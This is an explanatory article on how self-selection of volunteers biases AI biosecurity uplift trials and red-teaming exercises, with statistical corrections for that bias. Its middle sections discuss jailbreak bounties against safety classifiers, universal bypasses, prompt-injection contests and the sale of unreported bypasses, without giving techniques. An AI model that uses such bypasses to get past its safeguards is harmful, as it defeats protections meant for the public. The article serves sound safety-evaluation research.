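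To test whether AI can make up for missing expertise, two exercises at Anthropic had biologists work with AI experts to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. In June, teams with generalist biologists outperformed teams with specialists in plant disease. In September, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Every team in September had the model, so the exercise compared generalists with specialists and didn't measure uplift. But the results suggest that a capable generalist with AI can sometimes match a specialist with AI.

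Active Site's volunteers varied too little in experience for the trial to show whether experience affects uplift. Those who knew more biology didn't gain significantly more or less in cell culture, but none of the volunteers was close to being an expert.

#### Working in teams

Anthropic's participants worked in pairs, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial required volunteers to work alone and blocked email and messaging. Real attackers might divide the work, with one person handling the AI and another the experiments.

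AI may add little to a team that already has every skill it needs, but it may help a great deal if the team lacks one crucial skill. If a project needs three skills and a team has only two, the team's chance of success is close to zero until AI supplies the third. A lone novice who lacks all three may fail even with AI, in which case a trial of lone novices would show no uplift from the same AI that made the team succeed.

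#### The average person and the most capable few

Even if volunteers matched attackers perfectly, the average gain could hide the danger. Suppose AI would enable one novice in a hundred to succeed instead of certainly failing, and would do nothing for the others. The average gain would be one percentage point, which a trial of Active Site's size couldn't detect. A group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person. Yet if a thousand people tried to use the AI for an attack, about ten would succeed because of it.

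This is one reason why a change in average uplift doesn't translate directly into a change in risk. In a survey covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. That prediction depends on judgements about who might cause an outbreak and what other obstacles they would face, which no trial of volunteers measures.

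In another Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic used a criterion that focuses on the most capable participants. Ten PhD-level biologists used the model to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and Anthropic would have treated the result as notable if even one of them had produced a plan that graders judged both credible and substantially improved by the model. None did. Looking for a single success is the right approach for rare attackers, but ten people are too few. If one biologist in a hundred could produce such a plan, a group of ten would have only about a 10% chance of including someone who could. Recruiting more biologists would improve those odds, but only for abilities found among biologists willing to volunteer.

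## Who joins red-team exercises and what their findings show

In its trial with ten biologists, Anthropic looked for a single dangerous plan and paid little attention to the average. Developers use red-team exercises in the same way when they only want to show that a failure exists, but they also use them to estimate how often failures occur and to argue that none remain. Self-selection affects these three uses very differently.

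If two hundred people try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, one success is enough to show that the failure exists, whether or not that person is a typical user, as long as the developer can reproduce the result. Six successes would mean that 3% of users could do the same only if the two hundred participants resemble the users. If nobody succeeds, the chatbot may still be unsafe, because the people who could have succeeded may not have taken part.

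When people disagree about what counts as harmful, even a claim that a failure exists can depend on who took part. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked three reviewers to rate the success of 1,000 sampled attacks. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

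### Who takes part

In an early red-team exercise at Anthropic, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. Nearly all the workers came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Only 115 workers answered the demographic survey. Of those, roughly two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none was under 25. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so it couldn't check whether people with different backgrounds looked for different failures, or whether the 50 busiest workers resembled the rest.

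For a later programme, Anthropic chose its red-teamers more carefully. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty that offered to pay outsiders for finding flaws in filters meant to block requests for weapons information. Almost everyone came through a public announcement on Anthropic's website. A Claude model scored the answers in the 800 applications from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to get past a model's safeguards before. Only about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

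Scoring applicants for ethics makes sense when the task is to extract weapons information, but it also removes people who resemble attackers. The safety rules in misuse trials have the same effect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers represent only some potential adversaries.

Volunteer events have much looser entry rules. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 event at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, where over 2,000 volunteers tested leading language models. Many were security consultants, doctoral students in computer science or professional red-teamers, though the organisers also opened it to novices and children. People who had never heard of DEF CON or couldn't get there had no chance to take part.

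In autumn 2024, an online red-teaming exercise with the standards institute NIST was open to any adult living in the US. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. Their tasks included getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organisers then picked the team for an in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues say the team still had a broad mix of backgrounds, but selecting top scorers favours people who are good at the kinds of attack rewarded in the first exercise. Companies also selected themselves, because the in-person exercise covered only products that their owners had put forward for testing.

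Many people who sign up for red-team exercises do very little. In a contest described in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), 504 people registered and 217 were active. The other 287 solved none of the challenges, while a third of the active participants solved all eleven. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly people tested the systems.

The largest recent contests offer prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later Gray Swan contest with 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according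 to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

Companies also use their own staff as red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees often can't refuse a request to red-team a product or speak publicly about what they find. Self-selection matters less within such a team, but the team includes only people who wanted to work for the company and whom it hired.

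### Estimating how often failures occur

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends heavily on who keeps trying. Suppose ten experts make 1,000 attempts each and succeed in 6% of them, while 400 beginners make ten attempts each and succeed in 1%. The overall success rate is 4.6%, although the average participant's rate is only 1.1%. If the experts get bored and stop after 100 attempts each, the overall rate falls to 2%, which makes the same AI look more than twice as safe.

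Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of their red-teaming contest. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging after seeing how the AI had responded. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted. Neither percentage describes ordinary use, and Dziemian and colleagues say their results don't represent how often attacks succeed in the real world.

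The choice of whom to count can matter even more. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past an updated version of its filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that four of 339 participants (1.2%) got through all eight levels. Anthropic counted only people who had passed at least one level, to see how the filters held up against people with relevant experience. Among all 13,960 people who tried the demo, the success rate was 0.03%. The higher figure may be closer to the success rate of skilled attackers, but Anthropic selected that group partly by its success.

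Comparisons between models can be reliable even when the rates themselves aren't. Ganguli and colleagues assigned crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had, so the keenest workers couldn't all pick the same one. Their main comparisons held up after they adjusted for the most prolific and most effective workers. Dziemian and colleagues let participants switch between models but hid the models' names and varied their order. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

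Timing can still make a comparison unfair. OpenAI's o3 model was added late to the 2025 contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on it. Participants had presumably become better at attacking models by then, and the least successful may have given up.

### When nobody finds a failure

Suppose a chatbot has a failure that only people from one group would notice, such as speakers of a particular dialect, and that they would notice it in 2% of their sessions. If an exercise has n sessions and the group supplies a share s of them, the chance that nobody finds the failure is

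(1 − 0.02)^(ns)

With 200 sessions and a 5% share, the group has only ten sessions, and 0.98¹⁰ is 0.82.

| Group's share of sessions | Group's sessions out of 200 | Chance that nobody finds the failure | Total sessions needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | No number is enough |
| 5% | 10 | 0.82 | 2,980 |
| 25% | 50 | 0.36 | 596 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.13 | 298 |
| 100% | 200 | 0.02 | 149 |

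If the group's share stays at 5%, doubling the exercise to 400 sessions only reduces the chance of missing the failure to 0.67. Raising the share to 25% reduces it to 0.36 with the original 200 sessions.

An exercise that finds nothing may therefore be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure of this kind exists. If 200 sessions find nothing, the manager should lower that estimate only to 45% if the group supplied 5% of the sessions, but to 27% if it supplied 25%.

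The calculation also assumes that every session is an independent chance to notice the failure. That is optimistic when a few people do most of the work, as in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Suppose five people run the group's 50 sessions, ten each, and one person in fifty would always notice the failure while everyone else would always miss it. The chance that nobody finds it is then 0.90 instead of 0.36.

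None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal bypass, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. If every participant had the same independent chance of finding one, this result would make a chance above 1.6% implausible at the 95% level. Smaller chances would remain plausible, and the limit would apply only to people like those who took part.

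In the public demo, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal bypass. The earlier group of 183 found none, but the two groups could have been equally skilled. One success among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate a group of 183 would have a 58% chance of finding nothing. The demo also used a different version of the filters, had eight questions instead of ten, and gave participants quicker feedback, all of which could have affected the result.

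### Prizes, reputation and people who stay away

Bounties can attract specialists who would never do crowdwork, but the average pay may be modest. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on Anthropic's bounty programme, which paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. By comparison, METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial. In each of the two Gray Swan contests, the prize pool was about $86 per participant. An expert who expects to win may not care about the average, but one with well-paid work elsewhere has little reason to spend weeks competing for an uncertain prize.

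The form of payment also affects which failures people report. Anthropic paid most of its 2022 crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some reused one question repeatedly with a few words changed, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest that paying by the task encouraged this. The 2025 Gray Swan contest rewarded speed and being first to break a model as well as the total number of successes, so a slow, careful search for one rare failure was probably a poor way to win.

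Larger rewards for one kind of problem may draw people away from another. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal bypass of its biology safeguards to $50,000. In November, it raised the top payout in its separate bounty for security flaws to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Someone with the skills for both might reasonably look for security flaws first, although the choice also depends on how likely they are to win each reward.

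Some people red-team for reputation. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies often reward outside experts with job opportunities, free use of their models or bragging rights instead of money. But OpenAI's biology bounty requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In an earlier version (OpenAI, 2025), the agreement covered every prompt, response and finding. Such an agreement is a sensible precaution because a published bypass could help attackers, but it also gives researchers who depend on publishing, or hackers who want public credit, much less reason to take part. Applicants must also give their name and affiliation, which will put off people who prefer to stay anonymous.

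A person who finds a bypass can sell it, keep it for their own use or post it online instead of reporting it to a bounty programme. Higher bounties might persuade some sellers to report, but only those whose best offer elsewhere is lower. The bypasses most useful to criminals probably attract the highest offers, so the unreported failures may be worse than the reported ones. Nobody knows how many people withhold their findings, because those people have good reason not to say so.

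None of this weakens the evidence for a failure that someone reports. But it matters a great deal when a company treats a lack of reports as a sign of safety, because the company can't distinguish a bypass that someone has sold from one that nobody has found.

### Which failures people look for

Red-teamers often choose their own topics. Anthropic encouraged its 2022 crowdworkers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which protected them but may have shifted their attention away from the most disturbing harms. In the reviewed sample, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics, while child abuse, self-harm and human trafficking were much rarer. None of the workers tried to get harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff also found kinds of failure that didn't appear in the crowdworkers' data.

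*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics in three red-team datasets with those in conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The datasets came from the Anthropic crowdworkers, the DEF CON volunteers and the STAR exercise at Google DeepMind. The study took similar numbers of conversations from each source and sorted them into 20 clusters. The table gives the share of conversations in six of those clusters.

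| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Passwords and account security | <1% | 12% | <1% | 3% |
| Mathematics | <1% | 9% | <1% | 2% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | <1% | <1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | <1% | <1% | 0% | 13% |

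The two most common complaints in the last column of the table barely appear in the red-team data. Red-teamers seem to look for different problems from the ones that bother users. Some of this difference is no cause for concern, because users may flag an answer that is merely useless, and they could do things that red-teamers couldn't, such as upload documents.

Self-selection also can't explain all the differences between the exercises, because they set different tasks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied only the instructions in 22,500 simulated attacks and found that wording alone can change the results.

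### Recruiting and matching by demographic group

If people choose topics based on their own experience, a team of similar people will tend to overlook harms its members have never faced. Gillespie and colleagues point to social media companies, which at first relied on their own employees to judge harmful content and often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. All were between 20 and 35, and only two were women. They described risks to vulnerable users that often went unnoticed until after a product's release. The researchers recruited them through social networks and referrals, so they may not be typical of the profession.

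STAR tried to prevent such gaps by controlling both who took part and what they looked for. Weidinger and colleagues recruited 313 people, aiming for an even spread across gender and ethnicity, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. Of the recruits, 225 red-teamed a chatbot, 286 judged conversations, and many did both. A computer generated each red-teamer's instructions from randomly chosen elements, such as which safety rule to make the chatbot break. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also picked a target group by gender, race or both. Members of the target group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half.

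People from the target group usually also judged the resulting conversations, but the researchers had outsiders judge some for comparison. Quotas can limit the effect of uneven sign-up, but recruitment still fell short of its targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

Members of the target group were more likely than outsiders to think the chatbot had broken a rule. Members thought so in 45% of conversations, while Weidinger and colleagues give the figure for outsiders as 30% in one place and 39% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, because the outsiders' separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes are both 41%. The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50% for members and 41% for outsiders, but for stereotypes it was small enough to be due to chance.

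The two groups differed in what they objected to, not only in how lenient they were. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark. An exercise that used judges from only one group would therefore get a different failure rate and miss some kinds of failure.

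STAR found no significant difference in how often attacks succeeded between attackers who belonged to the group they targeted and those who didn't. Who joins a red team may still matter. STAR told all participants which group to target, so outsiders had to look for harms they might never have thought of otherwise. In an open exercise, people from the affected group might be the only ones to raise those harms, but STAR wasn't designed to test that.

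Red-teaming can also be hard on participants from affected groups. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people who red-teamed a model for the kinds of stereotypes they face. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attempts, 52 of which succeeded. They also found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, and one asked to stop early. If red-teaming is most unpleasant for the people whose experience is most useful for it, they have the most reason to decline.

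## Correcting for self-selection after the data are in

After a study ends, researchers can still adjust the result to account for the people who didn't take part, or work out how wrong it might be. Every correction relies on some information or assumption about the missing people. Researchers may know their age and education, or how many more of them would have joined for a higher fee. Sometimes researchers know only that these people's success rate must lie between 0% and 100%.

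### Weighting participants

Inverse-probability weighting makes each participant stand for several people. If people like her had a one-in-ten chance of entering the study, she counts ten times, once for herself and nine times for similar people who stayed out. If πᵢ is person i's chance of taking part and βᵢ is their gain from AI, the weighted average gain is

Σ(βᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

where both sums run over the participants. Nobody observes βᵢ directly, so in a real trial researchers weight the results within each group and subtract the control group's weighted mean from the AI group's.

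In the earlier two-group example, half of the 200 high gainers signed up, as did a tenth of the 800 low gainers. The weights are therefore 2 and 10. The 100 high gainers in the trial count as 200 people and the 80 low gainers count as 800, which restores the population's mix:

(200 × 30 + 800 × 5) / 1,000 = 10

This is the true average, whereas the unweighted estimate was 18.9.

The correction works perfectly here only because we know who the high gainers are in this example. In a real study, researchers have to weight by something they can record. Suppose they know only who has used AI before, and that group includes 150 of the high gainers and 350 of the low gainers. Sign-up still depends on gains alone, so 110 of the 500 experienced users enter the trial and 70 of the 500 newcomers do. Weighting the two groups back to equal size lowers the estimate from 18.9 to 18.0, so nearly all of the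 bias remains. Weighting removes the bias only if people with the same recorded characteristics gain the same amount on average whether or not they join.

Weighting can also make an estimate worse. In the earlier Argentine illustration, the errors from education (7% too low) and from experience with AI (9% too high) nearly cancelled. A researcher who knew the population's education but not its experience with AI would correct only the first error and end up further from the truth.

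The method also requires everyone in the target population to have some chance of taking part. Andrews and Oster make the same assumption in their own correction, described below. A group with no chance of taking part would have a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and the data would include nobody to apply it to. Researchers could weight the students in a misuse trial until their ages and technical skills matched a profile of likely attackers, but the result would still describe students of those ages and skills. The same problem arises if every developer who relies on AI for nearly all their work refuses to join a trial that takes it away.

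### Modelling the decision to join

People may join for reasons that nobody recorded. The economist James Heckman published a correction for this in 1979, and it uses the same formula that List applies to experiments. In a trial with participation rate p, the average gain among entrants is

E(β) + ρσλ(p)

As before, ρσ reflects sorting on gains, and λ(p) is larger when fewer people join. A single trial can't separate the true average, E(β), from ρσ, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. Researchers can get a second equation by randomly offering some people a larger fee to join.

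Suppose half of the people offered the larger fee join, and the trial finds an average gain of 12.4 among them. A tenth of those offered the smaller fee join, with an average gain of 15.3. The values of λ are 0.80 and 1.75, so

ρσ = (15.3 − 12.4) / (1.75 − 0.80) = 3.05

E(β) = 12.4 − 3.05 × 0.80 = 10.0

Heckman's method corrects for self-selection using data on individuals. Researchers estimate each person's chance of taking part, convert it into a correction term, λ, and include λ in the outcome regression. If the coefficient on λ is clearly different from zero, participants probably differ from other people in unrecorded ways.

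The method needs a variable that affects whether people join but has no other connection with the outcome. Age is unsuitable because it may also affect how much people gain from AI. A randomly assigned payment for taking part is much better, although it would fail if higher pay made people work harder and so changed how much the AI helped them. Without such a variable, the correction depends on assuming the exact shape of a normal curve, and participants' data alone can't show whether that assumption is right.

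Researchers have used the method in surveys that few people answer. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports on a survey of academic researchers with randomly assigned incentives and reminders. The response rate was 1.9% among people who got neither, and about 4.5% among those who got every incentive and two reminders. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) describes a similar design for professors at 158 American institutions, who were offered a chance to win a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, both, or neither. The researchers also compared the grants and publications of respondents and nonrespondents, which is possible in academia because those records are public.

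### How the corrections did against official records

Researchers can rarely check a correction, because they don't know the true answer. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) is an exception. It used a Norwegian survey about the first COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics agency had drawn 10,000 adults at random for the survey and had earnings and employment records for all of them, including those who never answered.

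Each person had a randomly assigned chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a $110 prepaid card for completing the survey. Overall, 47.4% took part. The rate was 45.7% with no incentive and 51.6% with a 7% or 10% chance of winning.

The larger incentive brought in more people but made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, participants without an incentive earned 18% more than the population, and those with the high incentive earned 30% more. The high-incentive group was also 10.8 percentage points more likely to be employed. In the survey, 58% of that group were employed after the lockdown. Comparing this with the official pre-lockdown rate of 57% would suggest that the lockdown had not reduced employment, when employment had fallen by about 7 percentage points.

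Randomly assigned incentives can reveal such a bias even without official records. If participation is unrelated to the answers, participants offered different incentives should give the same answers on average. In Norway, 7.5% of participants without an incentive had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the high incentive.

The same figures give an estimate for the people who took part only because of the incentive. Multiplying each percentage by its group's participation rate gives the share of everyone invited who took part and had applied for benefits. The difference between those shares, divided by the difference in participation, is

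(10.4% × 51.6% − 7.5% × 45.7%) / (51.6% − 45.7%) ≈ 33%

Dutz and colleagues get 32% from the unrounded data. The calculation assumes that a larger incentive never discourages anyone from taking part and doesn't change what people answer. The second assumption looks safe, because 98% of the answers about benefits matched the official records.

People who needed the incentive were therefore about four times as likely to have applied for benefits as people who answered without one. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in age, gender, immigration status or schooling, so weighting by those characteristics was unlikely to correct the bias, and it often increased it. In the high-incentive group, the survey overstated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and by 4.6 after. Dutz and colleagues also tried machine learning and filling in the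 missing answers statistically, but substantial bias remained each time.

The more ambitious corrections did no better. The table shows estimates of the share of adults in work before the lockdown.

| Method | Estimated employment |
|---|---|
| Official records (the true figure) | 57% |
| Participants, with no correction | 65% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds, using the random incentives | 34% to 83% |
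| Selection model with a straight line | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

The straight-line model assumes that employment rises or falls steadily with people's reluctance to take part, and Heckman's model assumes a similar relationship that follows a curve. Both moved the estimate in the wrong direction, and Heckman's correction more than tripled the error.

Dutz and colleagues trace the failure to the fact that people don't answer for two different reasons, which a single scale of reluctance can't describe. Some people see the invitation and decide that the reward isn't worth their time, while others never see it. The incentive attracted people who had earned about $6,800 a month before the lockdown, against roughly $3,700 for those who needed no incentive. The models therefore predicted that anyone who still hadn't answered was even busier and better paid. But people who answered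 only after a late reminder had earned about $3,200, which suggests that those who never noticed the emails were less well off.

AI trials that recruit through mass invitations, as the Argentine one did, could easily have this problem. Offering a larger fee lets researchers learn about people who read the offer and declined, but not about people who never read it.

Dutz and colleagues built a model that treats noticing the invitation and accepting it as separate steps. It needs further assumptions, including that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure chosen with the statistics agency's survey staff. The model's ranges contained the true value for five of the six outcomes. Adding a straight-line assumption made the ranges much narrower and brought most of them close to the truth, but the range for monthly earnings before the lockdown was $4,171 to $4,376, further from the true figure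 of $3,096 than the participants' uncorrected average of $3,795. The team developed this model after seeing the simpler ones fail on the same survey, so its better performance still needs to be confirmed on other data.

Researchers who didn't randomise incentives can sometimes use reminders alone to correct for self-selection, as in the survey of fruit growers described earlier. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) formalises this approach and compares it with Dutz and colleagues' method and with true population figures. It concludes that using reminders is probably better than making no correction, and that adding random incentives may be better still in some cases. It recommends particular caution when the outcome is rare or unpleasant, because people who have had a bad experience may be especially unwilling to answer questions about it.

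The Norwegian survey measured earnings and jobs, whereas an uplift study measures how much AI changes a result. People who join a study might differ a lot from those who don't in earnings but hardly at all in how much they gain from a chatbot, or the reverse. The survey therefore can't show how large sign-up bias is in AI trials, but it does show that a standard correction can be badly wrong even when the incentive is properly randomised.

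### Bounds

Bounds avoid guessing what the missing people are like. Researchers calculate the lowest and highest results that the missing data could produce and report the whole range. If a share p of the population takes part, participants average m, and no result can fall below L or above H, the population's average lies between

pm + (1 − p)L and pm + (1 − p)H

These are worst-case bounds. They are (1 − p)(H − L) apart, so they widen as participation falls. In Norway, where more than half of people didn't answer, the range for employment was 53 points wide.

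Worst-case bounds are almost useless for sign-up bias in an uplift trial, because AI could in principle change the success rate of people who didn't sign up by anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. With a participation rate of 2.4%, as in Argentina, the range for the population's average effect would be 195 points wide out of a possible 200.

They are much more informative about attrition, because most people who start a trial usually finish it. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues report cell-culture results for everyone assigned, but suppose for illustration that nobody knew the results of the 25 people outside the per-protocol sample. The known results would then be 51 successes among 64 people in the AI group and 40 among 64 in the internet group, with another 13 results unknown in the AI group and 12 in the internet group.

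| Assumption about the missing people | With AI | Internet only | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group all fail, internet group all succeed | 51 of 77 (66.2%) | 52 of 76 (68.4%) | −2.2 points |
| AI group all succeed, internet group all fail | 64 of 77 (83.1%) | 40 of 76 (52.6%) | +30.5 points |

The missing results could therefore turn a clear benefit into a very slight harm, or nearly double it. This range covers only uncertainty about the missing people. Adding ordinary 95% margins for chance at each end would widen it to roughly −17 to +44 points.

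Both extremes are implausible, since they require everyone who left one group to succeed and everyone who left the other to fail. In 2009 the economist David Lee published a way to get narrower bounds by also assuming that being in the AI group may cause some people to stay who would otherwise have left, or some to leave who would otherwise have stayed, but not both.

In the imagined trial of programmers, 108 of 120 people finished with AI and 96 of 120 finished without it. Under Lee's assumption, 12 of the 108 stayed only because they had AI, and their counterparts in the control group dropped out. Researchers don't know which 12 they are, so they calculate the effect twice, once without the AI group's 12 best results and once without its 12 worst. Apart from chance, the true effect lies between the two answers, but only for people who would have finished in either group.

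Dropout was more even in the Active Site trial. The per-protocol sample contains 83.1% of the AI group and 84.2% of the internet group, so the method trims the internet group by

(84.2 − 83.1) / 84.2 = 1.3%

That is less than one person out of 64. Trimming this fraction from the participants who failed slightly raises the internet group's success rate and gives an AI effect of 16.4 points, while trimming it from those who succeeded gives an effect of 17.7 points.

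Lee's range of 16 to 18 points is narrower than −2 to +30 only because of the assumption about who leaves. AI might have kept some struggling novices in the trial while its wrong advice drove others away. Equal numbers would then have left both groups, but they would have been different kinds of people, so Lee's bounds could miss the true effect. Exit interviews could help researchers judge how likely that is.

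### Trying a range of assumptions

If nobody knows how strongly people sort on their gains, researchers can show how the result changes under different answers. List recommends a grid of values for ρ, which measures that sorting. The corrected estimate is

trial's estimate − ρσλ(p)

The Argentine trial found an average gain in scores of about 1.01 standard deviations. If we count everyone who didn't enter as having declined, the trial's participation rate of 2.4% gives a λ of 2.35. The columns below use different values of σ, the spread of people's gains.

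| ρ | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | −0.17 |

If gains vary moderately, with a σ of 0.5, AI still helps the average person even under strong sorting, and the average gain would disappear only if ρ were about 0.86. With a σ of 1, a ρ of 0.43 would be enough. The grid doesn't establish which row is right, but it shows what somebody would have to believe to reject the conclusion.

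List takes the poor performance of standard corrections in Norway as a reason to be open about how much a volunteer sample can support, not as a reason to leave this out. But the grid makes the same assumptions as Heckman's model, a normal curve and the single scale of reluctance that failed in Norway, so varying ρ won't cover every way the estimate could be wrong.

Andrews and Oster offer a way to tie the assumptions to data. Their approximation is

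total bias ≈ Ψ × bias from recorded characteristics

Researchers first calculate how far participants differ from the target population in each recorded characteristic, and how much the treatment effect varies with it. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the bias from recorded characteristics. The selection ratio Ψ then allows for everything unrecorded:

Ψ = 1 + Cov(gain, unrecorded reasons for joining) / Cov(gain, recorded reasons for joining)

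If the unrecorded reasons are unrelated to gains, Ψ is 1 and the recorded characteristics account for all of the bias. If they add as much bias as the recorded characteristics, and in the same direction, Ψ is 2.

They apply this to the experiment on working from home at a Chinese firm, where about half of the call-centre staff volunteered. The firm had records for every eligible worker.

| Characteristic | All eligible workers | Volunteers in the experiment |
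|---|---|---|
| Daily commute | 97 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Has children | 16% | 20% |
| Married | 27% | 31% |
| Male | 39% | 44% |
| Education beyond secondary school | 46% | 40% |

Working from home raised the volunteers' performance by 0.271 on the study's scale. Adjusting for recorded characteristics gives an estimate of 0.289 for the whole workforce, which suggests that the volunteers gained slightly less than their colleagues would have. If Ψ is between 1 and 2, the average effect for the whole workforce is between 0.289 and 0.309. For that effect to be zero, Ψ would have to be −14.7, meaning that the total bias would have to be almost 15 times as large as the recorded part and run in the opposite direction.

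A large number like that is reassuring only if the recorded characteristics matter. If the firm had recorded only eye colour, the recorded bias would have been close to zero and Ψ would have had to be enormous to overturn the result, however unrepresentative the volunteers were. Andrews and Oster argue that commuting time and children are likely to be important reasons for wanting to work from home. For an AI trial, the equivalents would be skill at the task and experience with AI, and recording only age and gender would provide little reassurance.

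The approximation also assumes that selection into the study is fairly weak, so it suits a workplace where half the staff volunteer better than an online panel where one person in forty does.

### Which corrections suit a small trial?

Most uplift studies have roughly 50 to 150 participants, far fewer than the Norwegian survey. With 150 people split evenly between AI and control, chance alone gives the average effect a 95% margin of error of about 0.32 standard deviations. With 50 people, the margin is about 0.55. Correcting for self-selection usually widens it, and some corrections widen it so much that the estimate becomes useless.

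Heckman's model is too imprecise to be practical in most trials of this size. Suppose researchers recruit 75 people with a fee that half of those invited accept, and another 75 with a fee that a tenth accept. The margin of error on the corrected effect would be about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly three times the uncorrected one, and few researchers could achieve a fivefold difference in participation. With the Norwegian survey's rates of 45.7% and 51.6%, the margin would be about 5.5 standard deviations. Even that survey, which invited thousands of people, produced an estimate that 102% of those who needed the high incentive to take part had been in work before the lockdown.

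Weighting by one or two characteristics is feasible if researchers know how common those characteristics are in the target population, but it works badly when the trial includes few people from an important group. Suppose half of the target population has never used AI, but only 10 of a trial's 100 participants are newcomers. Each newcomer would count nine times as much as each experienced user, and the trial would be about as precise as an unweighted trial of 36 people. Half of the weight in the final estimate would go to just ten people, five with AI and five without. Researchers would do better to report the two groups separately and state that the result for newcomers is very uncertain.

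Andrews and Oster's method has a similar difficulty, because researchers must estimate how the effect of AI varies with each characteristic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that detecting such variation takes about four times the sample needed to detect the main effect. With a trial of 100 people, researchers might use the method with one characteristic as a rough check, but an estimate based on eight characteristics would be mostly noise.

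Bounds for attrition and a grid of values for ρ are practical at any sample size and need only simple arithmetic, but neither identifies the true answer. Researchers should report both alongside the ordinary margin of error, because in a small trial chance could easily matter more than self-selection.

### What to report

Readers can't assess sign-up bias unless researchers report who was invited. List proposes a selection table that compares participants with the people invited, or with the target population, on as many characteristics as possible. The call-centre table above is an example. He also asks for the participation rate, overall and by subgroup, which readers need to calculate λ.

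Such a table can show that a sample is unrepresentative, but it can't prove that one is representative. In Norway, the people who responded to the incentive were similar to the other participants in age and schooling but had very different working lives. After seeing the Norwegian results, J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, changed its advice to say that a high participation rate doesn't necessarily mean a small bias.

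Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based papers published in five leading economics journals between 2015 and August 2020 and found that nearly half didn't discuss nonresponse bias. Among papers whose authors ran their own surveys, 47% compared respondents with a reference population and 16% used weights.

The 2026 guidelines for AI trials would improve on that. They ask researchers to:

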